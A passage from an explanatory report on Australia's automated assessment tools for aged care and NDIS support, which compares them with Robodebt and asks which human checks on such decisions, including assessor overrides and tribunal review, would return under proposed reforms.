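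According to Chaney's paper, a review can take up to 90 days, and the reviewer can only reassess the person and enter the new answers into the same tool. The Administrative Review Tribunal can also order another assessment but cannot decide the level of care itself, according to an April 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily.

The department has defended the tool by arguing that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. It told the Ombudsman that it had run 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department has also blamed wrong results on what assessors enter. Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*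 objects that the department cannot reasonably blame assessors while forbidding them to correct the outcome.

Nobody has established how often the tool is wrong. The Ombudsman did not test whether its clinical results were correct, and much of the public evidence consists of complaints and the views of experienced assessors. Consistency is also a fair aim, since two assessors with complete freedom might give very different packages to people with the same needs. But the department could allow overrides only when there are written clinical reasons, and study those cases to find faults in the algorithm.

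The government has made some concessions. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported that the first, in July, had failed to quell anger. The government now expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year. Chaney complains that the government's fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". The Ombudsman recommended a broader power for officials to substitute their own decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation.

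On 6 October the department published information about the classification algorithm, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the algorithm's results. He found that the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The finding on 17.2 seems a little harsh, because a health department can hardly set up an auditor for the whole government. In November a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law to let assessors override the tool, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

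The comparison between aged care assessment and Robodebt is only partly right. DHS removed the people who gathered the evidence, whereas aged care assessors still gather it but no longer make the decision. Before Robodebt, compliance officers already used a program, Multical, to calculate debts from fortnightly earnings, and nobody thought they needed to overrule its arithmetic. The income test has one correct answer for a given set of earnings. A formula cannot determine in the same way how much help a frail person needs at home, so an assessor's power to disagree matters more in aged care than it did in debt work.

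### The disability support tools

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with significant disabilities. Chaney's paper describes a planned NDIS process, similar to the one in aged care, in which an assessor would enter information and a program would work out the person's support package. In September she told Parliament that the government was also introducing automated tools to decide who was eligible.

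According to her paper, nobody could change the program's result by hand. The Administrative Review Tribunal could only tell the agency to assess the person again and rerun the tool. This would be a weaker review than Robodebt recipients had, because an AAT member could reduce a debt to zero.

Parliament passed a bill to change the scheme in August 2026. In June, UTS (2026) had argued that the bill would wind back many of the protections that apply when a human makes a decision. UTS accepted that people are not always better than machines, and was more concerned that the bill covered more than simple decisions with no element of judgement. This critique came before the vote, so it does not prove what the final Act allows.

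Weisenberger (2026) writes in *Robodebt encore?* that the bill passed "amid denials about automation". The denials did not satisfy disability groups. In September, Ross Joyce, head of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, told Wright that people must know "there is always human oversight" and be able to challenge decisions.

### Which of the lost checks would come back?

The table compares the checks that DHS dropped in 2015 and 2016 with the rules in December 2026. The last column is based on published summaries of Chaney's bill.

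| Check that DHS dropped | Present rules | What Chaney's bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for evidence of fortnightly pay before raising a debt | The debt needs proper evidence, but a program may collect it | A risk assessment before the system starts |
| An officer reading the file and speaking to the recipient | No general requirement | No clear duty to do this in each case |
| Asking the employer when the recipient has no payslips | The agency may ask, but no general rule makes it do so | Nothing specific |
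| An officer deciding whether there is a debt | A program may decide | A person able to override high-risk decisions |

The law on evidence gives recipients the most protection, and it was already in force when DHS ignored it. Deanna Amato would have a stronger case today because she could cite *Prygodicz* and, in time, published tribunal rulings. But she would still have to find out about the debt first, and no general rule on automation would require an officer to ring her old employer after eight letters had gone to the wrong address.
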